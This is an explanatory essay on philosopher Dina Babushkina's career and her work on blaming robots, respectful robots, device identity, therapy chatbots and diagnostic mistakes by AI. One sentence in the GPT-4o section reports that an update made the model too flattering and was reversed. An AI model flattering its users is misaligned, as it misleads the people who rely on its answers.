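# Dina Babushkina: career and philosophy of artificial intelligence

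## Education, posts and collaborators

Dina Babushkina is an assistant professor of philosophy of technology at the University of Twente in Enschede, the Netherlands. Babushkina writes mainly about artificial intelligence and robots, and about what people may ask of machines, attribute to them and believe based on their output. These questions include whether it makes sense to blame a robot and whose mistake it is when a program mislabels an X-ray. Babushkina's two doctorates, however, are both on the British moral philosopher F. H. Bradley (1846–1924). The earliest papers on AI and robots in the university's list of Babushkina's publications date from 2020, the year of the second doctoral defence.

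### Two dissertations on Bradley

Babushkina's first doctorate, in the history of philosophy, dates from 2007 and dealt with G. W. F. Hegel's influence on Bradley's early work. It was probably from St Petersburg State University, whose department of the history of philosophy presented a Russian article on the same subject, Бабушкина's *Проблема соотношения терминов моральности (morality) у Ф. Г. Брэдли*, and named B. G. Sokolov as the author's supervisor.

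In the article, Babushkina compares Bradley's term "morality" with two of Hegel's terms. *Moralität* covers the individual will, with its motives, intentions and choices. *Sittlichkeit*, usually translated as "ethical life", covers the family, civil society and the state, in which the good of the individual and the good of the whole coincide. She argues that Bradley's "morality" matches neither. It is close to *Moralität* because it concerns a person's own acts, but it also includes the idea, from *Sittlichkeit*, that people realise themselves only as members of a larger whole. Bradley also held, however, that the self worth realising includes an ideal that goes beyond anyone's function in society.

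That last point grew into the second dissertation, in ethics, which Babushkina began a year later ("perhaps unwisely") and defended at the University of Helsinki on 4 September 2020. In the lecture that opened the defence, *F. H. Bradleyn moraalifilosofia*, Babushkina (2020) set out to correct a common reading of Bradley's main ethical work, *Ethical Studies* (1876). The reading comes from the title of the book's fifth essay, "My Station and Its Duties", which is also the name of a theory that the right thing for a person to do depends on the duties of their social role, such as parent or judge. If this were Bradley's own view, his ethics would amount to social obedience.

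Babushkina partly blames editors. Ralph Ross published an edition with only essays two to five, which made "My Station and Its Duties" look like the end of the book. In his introduction to a later printing of the full text, Richard Wollheim claimed with little argument that Bradley followed Hegel's dialectical method. This made the sixth essay, "Ideal Morality", look like a refinement of the fifth.

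Babushkina has three arguments against the picture, one of which is about the structure of the book. In a Hegelian dialectic, a claim meets its denial, a third claim resolves the two, and the process repeats from there. Babushkina tries to fit the seven essays and the concluding remarks to this pattern, and finds that Bradley would have needed one more essay to complete it. The essays do not follow the pattern, and Babushkina prefers to call Bradley's method "proto-analytic", closer to the early analytic philosophers than to the great system-builders.

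Another argument is that "my station and its duties" does not name a single theory. Babushkina separates four meanings:

- Hegel's ethics of *Sittlichkeit*, which Bradley rejects;
- positional duties, meaning simply the tasks that come with a position;
- the claim that moral duty often coincides with what our relations to others demand, where others are justified, from an ideal point of view, in expecting it of us (Bradley accepts this);
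- the claim that a positional duty binds morally if and only if the norms of relationships that exist prior to institutions justify it (Bradley accepts this too).

Babushkina also counts more than fifteen narrower theses that the phrase can stand for, some of which contradict each other.

The remaining argument depends on a distinction between "bottom-up" and "top-down" idealisation. Someone who idealises from the bottom up derives the moral ideal from the existing social order. Someone who idealises from the top down holds that how things ought to be does not reduce to how they are, and that reality has to change to meet the ideal. On a bottom-up theory, it is hard to fault a clerk who faithfully carries out every task of the job in an office that exists to cheat people. Bradley saw this difficulty and conceded that a state may be in "a confused or rotten condition".

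This last argument, about idealisation, seems the strongest of the three because it gives a reason why Bradley could not have accepted the theory. The other two leave open the possibility that he did, since a book can be un-Hegelian in form and still defend a morality of social roles, and one of a phrase's many meanings can be the author's own view.

On Babushkina's reading, Bradley instead held a view about the moral self, which Babushkina had sketched four years before the defence. *F.H. Bradley's conception of the moral self* (Babushkina, 2016) rejected the idea that the moral self is a bundle of suitable desires, beliefs or habits, and described moral life as a project. In the lecture, this lifelong project has two levels. On the "horizontal" level, people act on the commitments they have and revise them rationally, which makes them coherent. On the "vertical" level, they work out which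 commitments would be worth having in their circumstances; this set is the ideal self. They use it to judge and correct what they do on the horizontal level. The commitments worth having include those that come with social roles, those owed to others simply as human beings, and commitments to truth and beauty. Someone who walks out of the cheating office may be keeping a commitment owed to others as human beings at the expense of one that comes with a social role.

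The lecture's moral psychology also bears on her later work. According to Babushkina, Bradley treats emotion as part of moral belief. On this view, believing that cheating is wrong includes having a negative emotional attitude to it, and a person who sincerely believes it but feels no pull to refrain has only a non-moral belief. Babushkina does not discuss machines here, but if the view is right, a program that classifies cheating as wrong and feels nothing about it has no moral beliefs, however reliable its classifications.

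This reading was less new than the lecture alone might suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bradley's Moral Philosophy*, Stewart Candlish and Peter Nicholson had argued at length, in 1978 and 1990, against reducing Bradley's ethics to the duties of one's station, and the reduction is no longer accepted. Scholars still dispute an "add-on" reading, on which Bradley mostly accepts the theory of the fifth essay and supplements it in the sixth. The entry supports Babushkina's position on this, but she probably co-wrote it, so it is unlikely to be independent support. WordDisk's *F. H. Bradley*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, credits the entry to Babushkina (with her first name garbled) and David Crossley, and her Twente profile links to the entry.

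### Helsinki and Twente

Babushkina's move into AI began at the University of Helsinki. In a profile for 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities, Babushkina describes a postdoctoral post in the university's RADAR research group, on a project about responsible AI in health care. The university lists a matching RADAR project, Towards Responsible Artificial Intelligence, which the Kone Foundation funded from March 2020 to February 2024 to study ethical problems in particular uses of AI in social and health care. In another project, ERROR-AI, the group used actual cases instead of imagined future ones to look for legitimate ways to divide responsibility among the people who develop and use AI and robots.

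Babushkina then moved to Twente (the profile gives no year) and kept close research ties with RADAR. Alongside the assistant professorship, Babushkina is a research fellow of Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies, a research programme funded by the Dutch Gravitation scheme.

Babushkina leads the Ethics and Epistemology of AI initiative ("EthEpi of AI") with the philosophers of science Mieke Boon and Koray Karaca, as its co-founder and coordinator. This role is smaller, but it is the closest to Babushkina's own agenda. Babushkina also runs the initiative's reading group, which meets about once a month. On the University of Twente's *AI Ethics and Epistemology Initiative* page, the initiative claims that ethics "has reached its limits" in dealing with the moral problems of AI, and that the way forward is through epistemology, the study of knowledge and of what justifies belief.

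Babushkina's version of the claim is called "ethics-through-epistemology". On this view, people need to know what AI can and cannot do as a technology that imitates parts of human thinking before they can set rules for using it. In particular, they need to know whether its output is knowledge and, if not, what it is. Her colleagues Boon and Karaca approach this from science. Boon worries that people lose control over what they know when they hand cognitive tasks to machines that give them no insight into the problem, and compares AI to other aids to thought, such as books and calculators. Karaca studies how value judgements enter into building programs that sort cases into two classes.

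Some ethical problems with AI do not obviously depend on a theory of knowledge. For instance, one could ask who should own the profits from a machine even if its output were perfectly reliable. Babushkina's approach looks most promising where a person has to decide whether to rely on an output, and most of her examples are of this kind. In a paper for the journal *Philosophy of AI*, she calls AI a "cognition technology" and considers responsibility from the standpoint of the person making the decision.

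### Collaborators and current interests

Babushkina's most frequent co-author is Athanasios Votsis, who works in the CSTM section of the same Twente faculty. Votsis trained as an urban planner at Virginia Commonwealth University and as a human geographer at the University of Helsinki. The University of Twente also describes Votsis as a semiotician, a scholar of how signs carry meaning. They have written together about the identity of people and their devices and about AI-assisted diagnosis.

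Babushkina and Votsis have also worked together outside AI. In 2020 they presented a study at the European Geosciences Union's General Assembly that combined literary records with geographical computing to examine settlements and landscape in Homer's south-east Aegean during the Late Bronze Age. Votsis was first author and Babushkina one of seven co-authors on a May 2025 paper in *Urban Planning* that extends a scheme for classifying parts of cities by their local climate. In December 2025 the two organised an international symposium on virtualisation and culture.

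Babushkina and Bas de Boer wrote a 2024 paper on the limits of conversational AI in psychotherapy. "Social Robots and Society", a 2023 chapter in the disruptive-technologies programme's introductory textbook, has ten authors: Sven Nyholm, Cindy Friedman, Michael Dale, Anna Puzio, Babushkina, Guido Löhr, Arthur Gwagwa, Bart Kamphorst, Giulia Perugia and Wijnand IJsselsteijn.

In the University of Twente profile, Babushkina describes three current interests: AI as a participant in relationships between people; how personhood and agency change as people share their thinking and decisions with machines; and what happens to experiences, such as living in a city or being close to someone, when artificial agents mediate them. Babushkina applies this work mainly to health and social care, psychotherapy, companionship and cities, with particular interest in the perspectives of psychotherapy patients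 and of citizens. This focus on individuals fits a complaint on the initiative's page that mainstream AI ethics looks at society as a whole and pays too little attention to what is at stake for an individual.

### How a neural network labels an image

Many of the arguments to come concern deep neural networks, programs that learn from many examples to turn an input, such as an X-ray image, into scores for a set of labels. The image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, which the network passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, sums the results, adds a constant, and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. In symbols, a layer turns a list $x$ into a new list $h=f(Wx+b)$, where $W$ holds the weights, $b$ holds the constants, and $f$ is the simple function.

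The last layer produces one raw score $z_k$ for each label $k$. If the labels exclude one another, the usual final step is the softmax function, $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Suppose the raw scores for "pneumonia", "collapsed lung" and "healthy" are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the program reports pneumonia. (Where one image can show several conditions at once, designers normally score each label separately.)

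The weights start as random numbers, so the scores are useless at first. Developers then run the network on images that people have labelled and measure its error, commonly by taking $-\log p$ for the correct label. In the example, this loss is about 0.41 if the patient has pneumonia and 1.41 if the patient has a collapsed lung. An algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many repetitions, the network usually does well on new images that resemble the old ones.

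This procedure does not guarantee that a score of 0.67 means a 67% chance of pneumonia. The network also has no way to reject an image unless developers build one in, so the three-label program would still produce three scores that add up to one if it were given a photograph of a cat. Developers choose the training images, the layout of the layers and the loss, but not the individual weights, which may number in the millions. They often cannot explain why a particular image was labeled as pneumonia.

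### Whether machines can bear responsibility

That difficulty underlies much of the debate on machines and responsibility. Being morally responsible for an action or decision means being answerable for it, so that blame, praise or a demand for an explanation can be appropriate. Causing something is not enough, since a storm can cause a death without being answerable for it.

Bradley began *Ethical Studies* with the ordinary person's idea of responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides into three conditions for justly finding someone guilty. The accused must be the same person who did the act, the act must have been their own, and they must have had some understanding of its moral quality. An image-labelling network plainly fails the last condition, since it produces scores for "pneumonia" without understanding what a missed case means for a patient. It is harder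 to settle whether an output is the network's "own", because the output depends on weights that no person chose, though people designed the training procedure that produced them.

In his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", P. F. Strawson examined what are now called reactive attitudes, such as the blame, resentment and forgiveness that people direct at those they hold responsible. We resent a person who steps on our hand out of contempt much more than one who does so by accident, though it hurts as much, because we care about the attitude behind the act. We tend to take an "objective" attitude instead towards someone we regard as incapable of ordinary relationships, and ask how to manage or treat them. This raises the question of whether resentment towards a robot can ever be fitting, or is simply a confusion, like kicking a car that will not start.

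Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that, if machines cannot be responsible, the people behind a machine that learns may not be responsible for what it does either. We hold people responsible for what they can know about and control, and the makers and operators of a learning machine may be unable to predict or control its behavior. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where it seems that someone should answer for a harm but nobody fairly can. Robert Sparrow made a similar case about autonomous weapons in 2007.

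Critics reply that control over each output is too much to require. A hospital that chooses to install a program it cannot predict can still answer for that choice, much as the owner of a dangerous dog answers for a bite the owner did not foresee. Daniel Tigard, who denies that there is a gap, argues that our practices of holding one another responsible are varied and flexible enough to handle such cases. The main question is whether answering for the decision to use a machine is enough when one particular output caused the harm. A court can order the hospital to pay damages either way, but that does not settle who got the diagnosis wrong, which a patient may want to know.

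## Blame, respect and identity between people and machines

A patient who gets a wrong diagnosis may want to blame the machine involved. Babushkina addressed this kind of blame at a conference on social robots in August 2020, about two weeks before defending the second Bradley dissertation. *Robots to Blame?* (2020) argues that blaming a robot does not meet the rational conditions for blame, and that the same is true of related responses such as resentment, forgiveness and punishment. It also argues that blaming a robot is morally wrong in itself.

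### Blame without an offender

Strawson's point was that resentment responds to the attitude behind an act, which suggests what the rational conditions could be. Forgiving means giving up resentment that was fitting, and punishment makes sense only for someone who can understand its purpose. A robot that drops a patient shows neither contempt nor carelessness, so there is nothing to resent or forgive. Engineers can retrain the robot, but retraining does not make it understand that it did wrong.

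The second claim needs a further argument, because much irrational behaviour, such as swearing at a printer, wrongs no one. In the paper, Babushkina worries about what she calls moral sustainability, "the preservation of rationally justifiable moral values, norms, and practices". If people get used to blaming things that cannot intend harm, blame may lose its connection with what an offender intended. The habit could also let people off too lightly. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) told participants about an AI system that risks poisoning people by using a new type of fertiliser. Participants were willing to blame the system, especially if they thought it knew of the risk, and the more sophisticated it seemed, the more blame they shifted to it from its human user.

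That experiment concerned an imagined case, but it gives the worry some support. Both reasons, however, are about what happens if blaming robots becomes common. An argument that blaming a robot is wrong in itself would need a reason that applies even to a single outburst that nobody hears.

If Babushkina is right, some people who have been let down will have nobody they can properly blame. Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, give an example in a part of the chapter to which Babushkina contributed. A company says its care robot can look after an elderly woman's well-being, including by telling her how to dress for the weather. The robot gives her wrong advice and she falls ill. When her family complains, the company points to its small print, in which it denies any blame and tells customers to use the robot at their own risk. The result is a "blame vacuum", in which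 the robot has taken the place of the offender but nobody can properly blame it.

The company's small print does not settle the moral question, and a firm that sells a robot as a carer and then disclaims the care seems open to blame. But the family would be blaming it for how it built and sold the robot, whereas a human carer who gave the same advice might be to blame for not bothering to look out of the window. The vacuum is narrower than Matthias's responsibility gap, since it can remain even when a company accepts responsibility and pays. *Robots to Blame?* presents a choice between rethinking responsibility so that it covers machines and limiting the roles that machines take on in people's relationships, and its argument favours limits.

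Some philosophers favour extending blame to AI systems. They argue that blaming machines could serve many of the useful functions of blaming people, such as making clear that a norm has been broken or pressing for better conduct in future. This is a reason to blame machines, but it does not show that the blame would be fitting. Similarly, fear of a harmless junction might benefit a careless driver, but it would not be fitting. A complaint to the manufacturer may also achieve most of the same things without attributing ill will to the robot.

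A harder objection is that strict conditions on responsibility exclude too many people. We tell off a small child for hitting a sibling even though the child does not fully understand why it was wrong. One could answer that we do so partly because the child will grow to understand, which does not apply to a care robot.

*Who is responsible?* (2025) questions whether our blaming practices deserve protection at all. It uses Shannon Vallor's image of AI as a mirror to argue that robots expose existing failures in these practices, including their connection with gender inequality. Babushkina can reply that moral sustainability covers only practices that we can rationally justify. But then someone has to work out which practices those are, and a description of how people react to one another, such as Strawson's, will not be enough.

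### Respectful robots

A robot has no attitudes, so it cannot respect anyone. In *What does it mean for a robot to be respectful?* (2022), Babushkina argues that it can be respectful all the same. On her definition, a robot is respectful in the direct sense if and only if its interactions with people reflect the respectful attitude of the humans involved in its design and operation. This has two components:

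- principles govern the robot's actions;
- those principles reflect respect for persons on the part of the people who design the robot, introduce it and use it professionally.

Respect for persons is a commitment to the core values that make someone a person. Babushkina lists five: intellect, rationality of reactive attitudes, autonomy, personal integrity and trust in expertise.

A care-home robot might be designed to bring residents their pills and, out of concern for their autonomy, to respond to a refusal by explaining what the pill is for, accepting the refusal and telling a nurse. If a rival firm copied this behaviour exactly, but only because polite robots sell better, the copy would not be respectful on Babushkina's definition, even though no resident could tell the two robots apart. We treat people in much the same way, though the claim sounds odd when made about robots. For example,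 we think less of a salesman's courtesy once we learn that it was a technique.

The definition also guards against a danger that Nyholm and colleagues describe, citing Babushkina's paper. They warn that if we broaden the idea of respect to include machines, we may come to equate it with outward behaviour, and the attitude of valuing other people may fade.

The definition is harder to apply to robots that run on neural networks. Since developers do not set the weights directly, a well-meaning team may produce a robot that talks down to residents. That robot rightly fails the test. But if the training happens to work, it is hard to say whether principles govern the robot's actions or it merely behaves as if they did. Responsibility for the attitude is also spread over many people. A manager who brings in the robot as an excuse to cut staff visits could make it disrespectful without changing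 its code.

The second value on the list, rationality of reactive attitudes, connects this paper to the one on blame. A care robot that apologises warmly and promises to do better invites people to forgive it, though it cannot properly be forgiven. If respecting people includes respecting the rationality of such responses, designers have a reason to leave out the apology, or at least to have the robot tell people whom to complain to.

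### Devices that become part of their users

The papers on blame and respect treat the person and the machine as separate parties. Babushkina and Votsis dropped that assumption in their account of artificial identity, the distinct identity that a device gains by becoming part of how its user thinks and lives. They presented the account at a workshop in 2021 and published a longer version in 2022.

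They begin with anthropomorphism, the tendency to treat things as if they were human. They define it as requiring both a belief that an object has human or animal-like features and actions guided by that belief. They accept that it can do harm, since people may come to expect less of love and friendship, suffer when a machine cannot return their feelings, or start to treat other people as objects. But the tendency is old, and they think the remedy is to correct the belief, as it would be for someone who believes that a stone statue is angry with them. In their view, the debate about anthropomorphism distracts from something more distinctive of modern technology.

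In the "hybridisation" of personhood, capacities that we normally think of as making someone a person merge with technology. This requires no false belief, since people can rely on a laptop to remember, plan and write while knowing that it is a laptop.

The next step uses José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's idea of a cognitive extender. An extender is something physical or virtual outside a person that is coupled with them to enable, aid, enhance or improve their thinking, so that they lose all of its benefit, or more, when it is gone. They can lose more because people change how they work around a tool. Someone who has navigated by phone for ten years may be worse at finding their way without it than they were before they owned one. Some extenders make up for an impairment. In one of Vold and Hernández-Orallo's examples, augmented-reality glasses help Helen, a woman with Alzheimer's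 disease, to recognise people and plan her day. Other extenders do not make up for an impairment, and even a paper notebook can qualify if it is coupled closely enough with the person.

Babushkina and Votsis illustrate the harm with a man called Alan, who has set up a laptop, an operating system and a collection of calendars, notes and reminders that work well together, and has built his working life around them. Continual small program updates and occasional major releases then break the system, and some parts stop working. Alan can recover some of the data but not the arrangement, and he is less productive and less well as a result. Being able to restore files and replace hardware, the usual consolation, does not make up for this loss.

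Most devices are interchangeable copies, so Babushkina and Votsis need to explain how any of them could have an identity. They argue that a device has one when altering or destroying it would disrupt its user's life in a non-trivial way. An artist's favourite chisel could qualify, since even a repair might spoil it. The identity consists of real features, such as settings, modifications and stored memories, but it exists only "for-us", a phrase they take from Hegel. The device is not aware of its identity and has no need to go on existing.

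They argue that changes to the device can harm the user as a person, because the user has invested part of their personality in it. They conclude that the device has a right to persist, meaning that others should not alter, degrade or terminate it without being asked unless they can guarantee a smooth transition.

Babushkina and Votsis give two reasons for not modelling this identity on that of a person. One is that the two have different boundaries in time and space. A device has a fairly clear beginning and end, whereas philosophers disagree about when a person begins and ends. Software can also move to new hardware or run on several machines at once, and someone can rewrite its memory in an instant. Most theories of personal identity require some kind of continuity, which rewriting the memory this way would destroy.

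The other reason is that people and animals have a right to persist because of who they are, whereas a device has one only because of its user. Babushkina and Votsis support this by noting that people readily modify, update and replace devices. That is weak evidence, since they go on to criticise the practice of updating devices without much thought. Their remark that devices have no need to persist is a better argument.

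Babushkina and Votsis conclude that updating someone's software is not morally neutral, so developers should assess how an update will affect users' thinking and routines, and avoid disruptive changes that users did not ask for. They compare a bad update to a building company that returns your home every year to its state before you moved in, stripping the paint and removing some of the furniture. They also take up J. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos's idea that tampering with a person's extender can be an assault on the person, in which case compensation for damaged property is not enough.

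### Whose right is it?

An obvious objection is that the right belongs to the user. According to Nyholm and colleagues, Vincent Müller holds that mistreating a social robot may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the robot, just as it is impossible to wrong a pencil or a toaster. Alan's case seems to support this objection. Wiping the laptop wrongs nobody if Alan decides to do it, and the laptop loses its right to persist if Alan dies and no one else depends on it. Whenever the device has a claim, its user has one too, and the user's claim explains the device's.

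Babushkina and Votsis could accept nearly all of this, since they say that only the human has an interest in persisting. Speaking of the device's right draws attention to where the damage occurs, which is outside the user's body and often in something the law treats as ordinary property. But "Alan has a right that others not disrupt the system he thinks with" covers the same damage and is less likely to suggest that laptops have interests.

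OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, provides a test that Babushkina and Votsis could not have considered in 2022. In August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu. Many users protested, some saying that the change had upset their working routines and others that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. In January 2026 it gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

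The case shows why Müller's reference to owners is too narrow. If withdrawing a model can wrong only its owner, then OpenAI wronged nobody by withdrawing GPT-4o, because it owned the model. On Babushkina and Votsis's account, users can have a claim based on how much they relied on the model, whoever owned it. Their condition about smooth transitions also distinguishes the two withdrawals. The first came without warning, while the second gave users two weeks to adapt, though that may be too short for someone who had used the model every day for a year.

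The account also fits less well because Babushkina and Votsis locate a device's identity in what the user has put into it, and users could keep their old conversations. They lost the model's manner of responding, which came from OpenAI's training and was shared with millions of other conversations. If the pairing was more than the data, as one could say here and with Alan, then no part of the product is clearly outside the right to persist, and a company could hardly improve it.

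There was also a case for changing GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI had reversed an update that made the model too flattering. A user may be closely paired with a chatbot that is bad for them, and keeping the chatbot the same would then continue the harm as well as the pairing. Babushkina and Votsis acknowledge in a note that some pairings are undesirable and may need limits, but leave the question for later work. Their account therefore gives much stronger support to a duty to warn users and help them move to another model than to a duty to keep an old model running.

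An older case suggests that leaving a device alone may not be enough either. In 2014, Sony announced that it would stop supporting updates for older models of its robot dog, AIBO. Nyholm and colleagues write that some owners took this to mean their pets would die. Updates harmed Alan, but these owners needed them to continue. If a right to persist covers both cases, it sometimes requires a company to keep working for its customers, and it is unclear for how long or at whose expense.

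### Therapy and the disrupted self

Some people turn to chatbots when their sense of self is disrupted, which Babushkina and de Boer wrote about in "Disrupted self, therapy, and the limits of conversational AI" (*Philosophical Psychology*, 2024). Babushkina's work on Bradley suggests what therapy would have to do for them. On this view of the self, a bereavement or breakdown can upset both the coherence of someone's commitments and their sense of which are worth having. For example, someone whose long marriage has ended may no longer know what to make of the past twenty years. Better sleep would help, but they also need to find a way of understanding their life that they can accept and act on.

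The 2023 chapter gives a reason to doubt that a chatbot can do this. Nyholm and colleagues describe language models as computing which words are most likely to come next, whereas a human partner has intentions and plans and can take on commitments and obligations. This description of language models was already too simple for ChatGPT, which OpenAI had also trained on people's ratings of its answers, and newer models can carry out plans over many hours. The point about obligations is more convincing. A therapist who tells a client "you are being unfair to yourself" takes responsibility for that judgement and may have to defend it next week. If a chatbot produces the same sentence and it turns out to be bad advice, the client is in much the same position as the woman with the care robot.

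Clinical trials test a different claim, that chatbots can relieve symptoms. Kabrel (2025) notes in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* that the number of such trials is growing. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published one of the best known in March 2025. In it, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either used a purpose-built chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or stayed on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire fell by about 6 points with the chatbot and 2.6 without it. Users also rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

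This is good evidence that chatbots can be of some help. It does not show that Therabot works as well as a therapist, because the study compared its users with people still waiting for treatment. A lower depression score also does not show whether someone has put their life back together. Herbener and Damholdt (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy*, observe that little is known about how therapy delivered by an artificial agent produces change. A philosopher who claims that chatbots cannot repair a disrupted self should still be able to say what failure would look like. Researchers could follow patients for a year or more, compare them with patients of human therapists, and ask how they now understand what happened to them and what they have done since.

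*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* found differences in style that fit the products' purposes. Assistants provide information and solutions, while companion chatbots act as friends. Therapists more often ask questions that draw out what the client already knows, which earlier evidence suggests is more effective than giving advice. The study concludes that ready-made chatbots are no substitute for psychotherapy. However, it tested general products, and a company could train a chatbot to ask better questions. Such training would not remove a limit that comes from the chatbot having no commitments.

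Some users may not miss those commitments. Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had mental health conditions and had used language models for support. Their reasons for using a chatbot included its immediate availability, being able to disclose things at their own pace, and wanting to avoid judgement. On Babushkina's view of blame, if a chatbot cannot condemn what someone has done because it has no reactive attitudes, it cannot forgive it either. That may not matter much to someone who is ashamed of a harmless habit. Someone who has seriously hurt a friend may find it easier to tell a chatbot first, but will still have to talk to the friend.

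## Whether an AI system can make a mistake in diagnosis

When a doctor and a program reach a wrong diagnosis together, it is often unclear whose mistake it was. In *Are we justified attributing a mistake in diagnosis*, published online in August 2022, Babushkina argues that the mistake can never be the program's. She argues this first on the assumption that AI systems are tools, and then on the assumption that they are something more.

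### Why someone has to own a mistake

Babushkina treats responsibility here as a way of dealing with harm. A responsible doctor prevents unnecessary harm and limits unavoidable harm. When something goes wrong, the doctor acknowledges it, repairs what can be repaired and tries to stop it happening again. Patients can also expect doctors to know the limits of their instruments, and Babushkina sees no reason to exempt AI from this expectation. For example, staff who X-ray one part of the body shield the rest because researchers found that X-rays can damage tissue, and medicines have a maximum dose for a similar reason.

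All this depends on the ownership of mistakes, which means properly attributing a harmful event to an agent whose professional competence obliged them to avoid it. If a hospital blames a missed pneumonia on "the software", nobody has a reason to ask how the doctor used the output, and the next patient runs the same risk. The hospital is then treating the program as the offender even though it is not a proper object of blame, as with the care robot that gave bad advice about clothes.

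Some misdiagnoses are nobody's mistake, but Babushkina is concerned with preventable ones, where one could reasonably expect any properly trained professional to get the diagnosis right. BMJ's *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) makes a similar distinction, holding that doctors who misdiagnosed the first Covid-19 patients made no mistake because no knowledge of the disease yet existed for them to misapply.

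### Errors and mistakes

An error, in Babushkina's usage, is a gap between the actual result and the correct or expected one. A blood-pressure monitor with a low battery produces errors. A mistake is a failure that we trace to an agent's cognitive states, and it has to meet three conditions:

1. The agent aims at a correct judgement and fails.
2. The agent is able to deviate from the path that guarantees the correct result.
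3. The agent was at liberty to deviate from the path laid down in advance.

Suppose a man left his wallet at home but says that a friend stole it. He is mistaken if he sincerely believes this, lying if he knows it is false, and bullshitting if he does not care whether it is true. The condition about being able to deviate rules out someone who can only follow the correct procedure, since any wrong result must then have another cause. The liberty condition excuses the man if a hypnotist planted the belief and he could do nothing about it.

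A tool meets none of the conditions for making a mistake. It has no beliefs, does not aim at the truth, and cannot depart from its function (we value tools partly for being predictable). So when a tool produces an error, the people who rely on it have made the mistake. For example, a doctor may run a network on patients unlike those in its training images, or a programmer may have skipped proper validation.

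Babushkina does not think this makes a machine's errors minor, since a network can quickly repeat the same error across many patients. Two of the Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* had the same worry. They said that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, while an AI system's failures are systematic.

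Engineers use the word "mistake" differently from Babushkina. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls a harmful output a mistake when the AI system did not know that the output would lead to harm its developer did not intend. This definition separates harm due to missing information or ability from harm that a system causes knowingly, which helps in deciding how to fix the system. It does not establish who should answer to a patient for the harm, so a "mistake" in this sense can still be only an error in Babushkina's sense.

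### The diagnostician who computes like a network

Anyone who thinks a diagnostic system is more than a tool has to explain what further role it has and why we should accept that it has one. Babushkina then argues that even a person in the system's position would not own the diagnostic mistake. In her thought experiment, a traveller, T, has fatigue, chest pain and difficulty breathing, and sees a diagnostician in each of two possible worlds.

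In one world, T's X-ray is assessed by Π (pi), a human being who computes exactly as an image-classifying network does. Π never meets T and receives only a grid of numbers, without knowing that it is an X-ray or that it shows lungs. Someone else, Λ, has sorted earlier images under the labels "condition x", "condition y" and "condition w", and has not told her how. A technician, K, has used those images to build a filter, much as developers train a network. Π applies the filter and reports that T's image is 10% similar to the pattern for x, 40% to that for y and 50% to that for w. Her judgement about T's condition turns out to be wrong.

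Whether Π made a mistake depends on what she was trying to do, and Babushkina considers three tasks that people call pattern recognition:

- If the task is to find any similarity at all, Π cannot fail, because any two images are alike in some respect, if only in their background.
- If it is to match the image to one of K's patterns, the result can be wrong, but the cause lies in the labels, the reference images or the filter, and Π controls none of them. Babushkina allows that Π might own such a failure if she had built the filter herself, unless bad labels or unrepresentative images were the cause.
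- If it is to answer T's question, "What is wrong with me?", Π did not fail, because she never tried. That question calls for an open-ended search for explanations, and all Π could do was compare numbers with three patterns.

The softmax scores described earlier always add up to 100%, so "50% w" may mean only that w scored higher than x and y, even if T's problem is with his heart.

In the other world T sees Ω (omega), who follows the best practice in the medical literature. She asks how the symptoms began and developed, and about T's past illnesses, family and work. Babushkina quotes an estimate that this history alone is enough for about two thirds of diagnoses. Ω then examines T. If the answer is still unclear, she forms a hypothesis, orders tests, interprets the results using what she knows about T, and checks with him whether the explanation fits. For Babushkina, a diagnosis explains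 the patient's symptoms, where possible by their cause, in a way that leads to treatment or helps the patient live with the condition. Ω can fail to give such an explanation, and if she fails because she ignored a relevant symptom, the mistake is hers.

If Π's output counted as the diagnosis, T would lose the explanation of his symptoms. He would also lose influence over what the diagnosis is for. He may care about a chronic itch or an illness that could surface in ten years, while whoever chose the labels cared about immediate threats to life. He would lose Ω's safeguards too, because Π cannot doubt her method, consult a colleague or notice that T is unlike the people in K's images. Complex cases that fit no label may therefore go undiagnosed. To be honest with T, Π would have to tell him that his case may be untypical, that she cannot vouch for the labels and that her result concerns only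 his lungs.

### Duties of clinicians

Babushkina concludes that hybrid decision making, in which a person and an AI system each do part of the cognitive work, calls for new duties about knowledge. When a diagnosis rests mainly on an AI system's output, clinicians must take all precautions against misunderstanding what kind of system it is, misinterpreting its output and relying on it too much. Ignoring the system's known limits may be a type of negligence. Developers who fail to work out its limits or explain them to users may be in breach of responsible design.

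The resulting misdiagnosis cannot be excused as an accident either. An accident is a harmful event that was no one's fault and that no one could reasonably be expected to foresee and prevent. Harm that someone could have prevented by using available knowledge is not an accident. The paper does not argue for or against using AI in diagnosis.

These duties do not make someone responsible for every harm. Suppose a well-tested network labels 95 in 100 X-rays correctly, its makers report this accuracy, and a doctor uses it on the right kind of patient. About five in every 100 patients will still get a wrong label. Those errors are expected, yet nobody has misused the network and it is not broken. Babushkina can say that what matters then is what the doctor did with the label. But if no reasonable check would have exposed the error, nobody made a preventable mistake.

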